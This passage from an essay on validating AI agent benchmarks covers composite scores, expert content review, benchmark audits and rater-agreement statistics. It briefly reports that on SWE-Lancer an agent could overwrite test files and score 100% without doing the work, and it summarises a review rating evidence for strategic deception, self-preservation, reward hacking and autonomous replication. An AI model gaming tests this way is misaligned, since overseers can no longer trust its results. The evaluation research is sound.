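Two agents with the same published reliability, 0.76, illustrate the effect. One scores 0.76 for consistency, 0.59 for predictability and 0.93 for robustness. The other's scores are more even, at 0.70, 0.74 and 0.85.

| Way of combining | Uneven agent | Even agent |
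|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| Geometric mean | 0.747 | 0.761 |
| Product | 0.417 | 0.440 |
| Minimum | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The even agent is eleventh on the leaderboard. It would be ninth by geometric mean and joint eighth by minimum.

A weakness should count for more when a strength elsewhere can't make up for it. Steady running costs don't help a customer whose booking the agent has wrongly cancelled, so there is a case for multiplying safety into the total, as Claw-Eval does. When each factor is the probability of completing one stage of a job, given that the earlier stages succeeded, the product is the probability of completing the whole job. The three dimensions of reliability aren't stages, so their product has no such meaning.

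Products and minimums are very sensitive to a low score from a small sample. Baali and Raj publish four separate views of each voice agent. Qwen2.5 3B scores 0% on the identity-check view, which is based on 18 calls. The arithmetic mean of its four views is 10%, ahead of GPT-5.4-mini's 5.5%, but its geometric mean is 0%, behind GPT-5.4-mini's 5.4%. The result from those 18 calls is compatible with a true pass rate as high as about 18%, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

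In the scaffold study, by contrast, the choice of mean hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues use a geometric mean across models to penalise scaffolds that work well with only some of them. Switching to an arithmetic mean changes each scaffold's score by at most 1.06 points out of 100 and doesn't change the ranking, because no scaffold did extremely badly with any model.

Huang and colleagues also use a product, but to decide which dimensions belong in their rubric. They multiply how well the rubric separates models, how repeatable it is, how well it transfers to new scenarios, and how little its dimensions overlap. To reduce the overlap, their software tried dropping a dimension that separated models well, but it rejected the change because the product fell. Using a product makes it harder to inflate one factor at another's expense but doesn't prevent it, contrary to what they say. If one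 factor falls from 0.50 to 0.45 while another rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the product still rises.

### Publishing a profile without a total

If a composite score depends so much on how the analyst computes it, one option is to leave it out. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for banks and their regulators, does this. Its profile states what an agent may do, where, how independently and under which controls, and reports each reliability metric separately. It also sets floors, pass-or-fail conditions that the evaluators fix before testing. Failing a safety floor blocks the profile, however good the agent's average performance is.

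The profile's one headline figure rates the evidence for a claim, not the agent itself. An institution's own unverified description is level 1, its own tests are level 2, and independent tests are level 3. Each of the four parts of the claim gets a level, and the headline figure is the lowest of the four. A minimum suits this purpose well because independent tests of an agent's permissions don't show whether its controls work.

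An average can hide a large change in one dimension, as results from Huang and colleagues show. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the other eight dimensions fell by an average of about 0.05. The average over all nine fell by only 0.32, which could be mistaken for a small general decline. When GPT-5 was instructed to listen instead of solving problems, its score on the advice dimension rose by 3.46, so the separate score also revealed a fix that the average would have concealed.

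The argument for a total score is that buyers who have to choose an agent will combine twelve separate numbers somehow, probably with less thought than the evaluator would. Setting floors doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to decide where they go. On the reliability leaderboard, a consistency floor of 0.80 would admit two agents, while a floor of 0.75 would admit seven, including one that solves only 27.6% of its tasks.

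Baali and Raj offer a reasonable compromise. Their headline score is the percentage of test calls that passed, and they publish the separate views beside it without averaging them in. The severity threshold still has much of the effect that weights would have, as the Claude results show, but readers can see it and argue about it. Evaluators who publish a weighted average can also help readers by stating how far the weights would have to change before a different agent ranked first.

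### Stable scores that are wrong

A ranking can stay the same in all of these tests and still be wrong, because recomputing a score only reveals errors that vary with what the evaluator changes. For example, an evaluator who has only the transcripts of the billing calls might get the same ranking with different judges, weights and thresholds, and still not learn that callers were waiting more than three seconds for a reply. Across the 13 configurations, 33% of failed calls failed only on events that Baali and Raj measured from the audio.

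A wrong answer key causes the same problem, because reweighting consistency or robustness in the overall score won't correct verdicts based on that key. Scripted agents have a related limit, since each tests only for a shortcut somebody has already thought of.

Finding errors like these takes evidence from outside the scoring system. Grynets and colleagues ran migrated database code against a real Oracle database instead of relying on the migration system's reports of success. Of the 216 units they checked, 108 were demonstrably correct.

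## Expert review and human labels

Statistics can show that Claw-Eval's robustness score rises when an agent repeats a failed call until it works, but someone who knows booking work has to judge whether a robust booking agent should do that. Test developers call the organised form of this judgement "content review".

Experts can judge whether the definition of reliability is right, whether the tasks leave out part of it, and whether the scoring rule gives credit for the right things. Omissions are especially hard to detect from scores. If no benchmark includes a forbidden request, agents' scores can agree closely across all the benchmarks, and no one could find the gap from the data. An airline's compliance officer would probably notice it after reading the task list.

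### Content review and Lawshe's ratio

The usual procedure is simple:

1. The evaluator writes down the definition, what it excludes, and which decision the score is for.
2. The evaluator recruits experts who know the setting and didn't write the items.
3. Each expert, working alone, rates how relevant each item is and says whether its scoring rule fits.
4. Each expert lists anything the items leave out.
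5. The evaluator compares the ratings, revises the items and asks again.

For an agent metric, an item can be a task, a line in a rubric, or a behaviour that the score is supposed to reward.

In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a way to summarise the ratings in step 3. Each expert calls an item essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N experts choose "essential", the content validity ratio is

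(n − N/2) ÷ (N/2).

The ratio is 1 if all the experts choose "essential", 0 if half of them do, and −1 if none do. Suppose ten experts rate two behaviours as parts of an airline agent's reliability:

| Behaviour | Essential | Useful | Not necessary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries after a timeout | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Declines a forbidden request | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

Lawshe's minimum content validity ratio for a panel of ten experts is 0.62. An item that eight of them rate "essential" scores only 0.60, so it needs nine such ratings to pass. The item on declining a forbidden request passes, but the item on retrying does not.

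The minimum is meant to rule out chance agreement. If each of the ten experts tossed a coin, at least eight would vote "essential" 5.5% of the time, and at least nine would do so 1.1% of the time. But a coin toss is an odd comparison because the experts choose among three answers. If they picked one of the three at random, seven or more would vote "essential" only about 2% of the time. An item with seven or eight votes therefore deserves discussion before anyone drops it.

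The ratio also treats "useful" and "not necessary" alike, and it covers only the items that someone thought to include. Step 4 has no formula, but it may well be the most valuable part of the review.

Nine of the ten experts on this invented panel consider it essential to check for unauthorized changes. Rabanser and colleagues check for these directly only in their safety metrics, which their overall reliability score leaves out. A buyer who reads only the overall score would therefore miss this information.

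### Reviews of published benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. A keyword search cut 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts then read the 522, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

| What the paper does | Share of papers |
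|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Compares it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors only suggest that their design captures what users want.

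One main reviewer coded each paper. A second reviewer independently coded 46 of them, and the average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but coding errors can't easily explain the wide gap between the 78.2% of papers that define a concept and the 16.0% that use statistics.

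Readers can judge whether numbers support the claims people base on them. Bean and colleagues consider the GSM8K problem set generally valid for grade-school maths, but they want more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning". Rabanser and colleagues make a similar stretch when they infer from a high accuracy ratio that models handle failures gracefully.

Experts can also write their judgement down as a checklist for others to apply. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the paper that also ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench. They drew on their own experience of building benchmarks, on 17 widely used agent benchmarks, and on faults that other researchers had reported. The checklist has three parts:

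- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability in question.
- Outcome validity: a pass means that the agent really did the task.
- Reporting: the benchmark's developers disclose its weaknesses and help readers interpret the scores.

They applied it to ten agent benchmarks and gave each benchmark one point per item satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

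The points are a crude measure of how serious a flaw is, because a benchmark loses as many points for failing to specify a software version as for letting the agent access the answers. The experiments that followed are more convincing. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing the work. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of the 46 browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed, and this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

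The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a security benchmark. The benchmark had counted one type of database attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in a log, whether or not the database had executed it. This rule alone inflated scores by 32.5%. Someone who understands the attack could find the error by reading the rule, but not by comparing leaderboards.

### What coding benchmarks claim to measure

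A reviewer can't judge whether a benchmark covers its construct if its developers never name that construct. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their newest models. Only two came with an explicit statement of what they measured. For six others, one researcher inferred a label from the task description. The team excluded the ninth from this part of the study because its announcement contained too little information.

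Seven of the eight benchmarks report a pass rate, and two of those add rubric scores. Berndt and colleagues argue that passing tests on a finished change is evidence of skill at implementation. It isn't necessarily evidence that an agent can work out requirements, design a system, or review or maintain code, all of which a name like "software engineering capability" also covers.

The inferred labels weaken this argument for some benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro gets the label "software development capability" because its paper says it captures the complexity of real-world software development. If a reviewer chooses a broad label and then finds the tasks too narrow for it, the reviewer has created part of the mismatch. Developers who leave readers to guess what a benchmark measures are also partly at fault. Berndt and colleagues don't conclude that any benchmark is invalid, and they didn't check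 systematically what validation the developers had done.

### Strict and generous raters

Expert judgements can depend heavily on where the experts set their thresholds. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties that could make an AI system hard to control. Three of the researchers rated the construct, content and external validity of each study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and they kept the majority rating. External validity here means whether the findings would hold outside the experiment.

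A study's evidence is "speculative" if it has even one "insufficient" rating. If most of its ratings are "caution", the evidence is "weakly plausible" when the study found the property and "weakly implausible" when it didn't. If most are "reasonable", the evidence is "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" instead. The team then combined the studies of each property into one label.

They also used a language model to help work out how the labels would change under two hypothetical raters, one stricter and one more generous. For example, if a study tested only one family of models, the strict rater would call its external validity insufficient, while the generous rater might only advise caution.

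| Property | Actual ratings | Strict rater | Generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion, self-preservation, reward hacking and goal misgeneralization (the same for all four) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
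| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

Every label changes under at least one of these raters, and the label for situational awareness (whether a model knows what it is and what situation it is in) reverses direction. The labels therefore depend on the boundary between "caution" and "insufficient" as well as on the studies. This review gives readers enough information to see that, which few reviews do.

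The "speculative" label also merges different cases. Uuk and colleagues point out that a study with a positive finding in an artificial setting can get the same label as a study that found nothing. Although the three researchers scored separately, their votes weren't fully independent because they had some of the same model-written critiques of the studies.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers can agree often because one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 traces for policy violations. Both flag the same 4 traces, each flags 4 more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 88. They agree on 92% of the traces.

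Each annotator flags 8% of the traces. If they flagged traces at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92, or 85.3%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) = 0.46.

That is a fairer summary than 92%, because the annotators agreed on only four of the 12 traces that at least one of them flagged. The same formula gives a kappa of 0.07 for the 56.2% agreement between Im's LLM judge and native scoring.

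Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha pools the annotators' labels to estimate chance agreement, and here it also comes to 0.46. Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters who both label every item. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also treat a 4 and a 5 on a severity scale as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

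Neither statistic establishes validity. Caban gives the example of a program that marks answers about the capital of France by searching for "Paris". It would consistently pass "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". Human annotators can also agree on a wrong label. If two annotators follow a codebook that doesn't mention unnecessary refusals, they may agree perfectly that an agent that refuses every customer is compliant.

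### Caban's survey of 55 papers

Caban coded 55 papers on agent evaluation from 2022 to 2026 and found that 26 (47%) reported no rater-agreement statistic. Five more reported only a raw percentage, so 31 lacked a statistic that corrects for chance, although Caban also uses 26 for this count.

The 47% isn't an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose the papers to illustrate different reporting practices, and one of the nine categories consists of major benchmarks with automatic grading. Five of the 55 papers contain no ratings of their own, so they had no agreement to report. Caban treats the lack of an agreement statistic for τ-bench and SWE-bench as a validity gap, but argues elsewhere in the paper that agreement is undefined for them because a fixed program does the grading. The fairer criticism is probably that their developers could have compared the program's grades with human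 ones.

A second main finding, that about 80% of the papers use agreement statistics wrongly, incompletely or not at all, is much less certain. Caban and three language models from different companies each read and coded every paper. They agreed well on which statistic a paper reports (α = 0.834) but much less well on whether it suits the study's design (α = 0.536), and the 80% figure depends on the second question. Their individual estimates of the share ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Caban recommends an alpha of at least 0.67 even for exploratory work and accepts that 0.536 falls short.

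### Multiplying validities

Caban's model, which multiplies the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the judging, has a sensible idea behind it. A good judge can't restore what the tasks left out. The difficulty is that the three numbers aren't on a common scale:

- Task validity is 1 minus the distance between the actual mix of tasks and an ideal mix that nobody can observe.
- Simulation validity is a correlation-like measure of how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones.
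- Judging validity is a chance-corrected agreement statistic such as kappa.

The conclusion can depend on whether annotator agreement is measured as raw agreement or as kappa. If task validity is 0.70 and simulation validity is 0.80, the product for the two annotators in the example above is 0.52 with their raw agreement of 0.92, and 0.26 with their kappa of 0.46. Caban advises against relying on an evaluation for consequential decisions without independent validation if the product is 0.50 or less, and would redesign the evaluation if it is 0.30 or less. The same evaluation would therefore be just above the first threshold with raw agreement and below the second with kappa.

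When errors at different stages overlap, validity can exceed the product that Caban presents as a heuristic upper limit. Suppose each of the three stages spoils 30% of the episodes. If the errors are independent, 34% of the episodes survive all three stages, which equals the product. If all three stages spoil the same episodes, 70% survive. Without evidence on how the errors relate, the model is not a reliable best case or worst case.

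The published inputs also have problems. Caban uses a task validity of 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks, but this value comes from the airline tasks, 38% of which a do-nothing agent passes. The same agent passes 6% of the retail tasks, which would give 0.94. Caban writes that better tests changed 41% of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, while Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the positions in its top 50 are incorrect. Caban doesn't calculate a total for any real benchmark, because none of the five configurations in the comparison has a usable figure for judging.

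Reporting the three stages separately would avoid most of these problems. An airline could then see that its simulated customers are poor stand-ins for older callers and know what to fix, which it couldn't work out from a product of 0.26.

### Who counts as an expert

The right expert depends on the question. Bean and colleagues used 29 reviewers who specialized in machine learning and language processing, and matched them to papers by area. These reviewers were well placed to judge sampling and scoring. A review of whether an airline benchmark covers the requests that matter should also include people who write the policy, handle complaints and maintain the booking system. In FrontierCode, one of the coding benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues examined, the maintainers of each software project write the tasks and acceptance criteria for that project, which makes sense if the claim is that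 a maintainer would accept the agent's code.

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, studied 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading social-science journals that had used language models to measure social concepts. The comparison labels came from domain experts, students and crowdworkers, among others, and many papers didn't report the labelers' expertise. Im's human labels are better documented, but they come from Im and a colleague at the same company, so they don't show whether an airline's staff would agree with them.

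Experts can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the panel above, retrying after a timeout got six votes out of ten. Suppose all six came from people whose agents have to handle failed calls themselves, and the other four from people whose scaffold retries automatically. The ratio is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second. Each group has a clear and reasonable view of what its own agents need, although the overall ratio of 0.20 makes the item look vague or marginal. The evaluator should report the groups separately, or decide which use the score is for and recruit a panel for that use.

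Caban describes a harder case, in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health and reached an alpha of −0.203, which means they agreed less than they would by chance. Caban concludes that the construct is too poorly specified to measure reliably. That may be right, but three raters with clear and incompatible standards could produce the same alpha. Reviewers need the raters' reasons to tell which explanation is correct, so a content review should collect comments as well as votes.

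### Language models as reviewers

Language models are much cheaper than panels and can read every trace. They already seem useful for questions with a definite answer, since Caban's three models mostly identified the same statistic in a paper as Caban did. Agreement was weaker on whether the statistic was suitable, but Caban had no second human coder, so the study can't show whether people would do better. Agreement among the experts in the review by Bean and colleagues was only 0.524, though they answered different questions and their agreement was measured differently.

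The evidence the models give for their answers needs checking too. Caban asked them to support each answer with a quotation, and 8 to 10% of the quotations didn't appear in the paper.

Using several models isn't a dependable substitute for human annotators. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. Agreement with people was 0.567 for a single GPT-4o mini judge and only 0.432 for a group of three models. Newer judges may do better, but an evaluator has to test that on the labels in question, because agreement among models can hide a misunderstanding they share.

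A larger problem arises before labelling starts, when researchers don't define the concept they ask a model to measure. This happened in 29 of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues studied. One prompt asked whether a post was offensive without defining "offensive". The model then has to supply its own definition, which nobody reviews. An airline has the same problem if it asks a judge whether its agent was "reliable" without defining the word.

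Models can still help with content review. A model could read an airline's policy and suggest behaviours the test omits, such as offering to rebook a customer whose flight the agent can't change. The panel could then rate each suggestion. Replacing the panel's votes is harder, because they depend on what the airline needs from its agent and which mistakes it can tolerate. A model can predict how the compliance officer would vote, but the airline would have to check the prediction with the officer.
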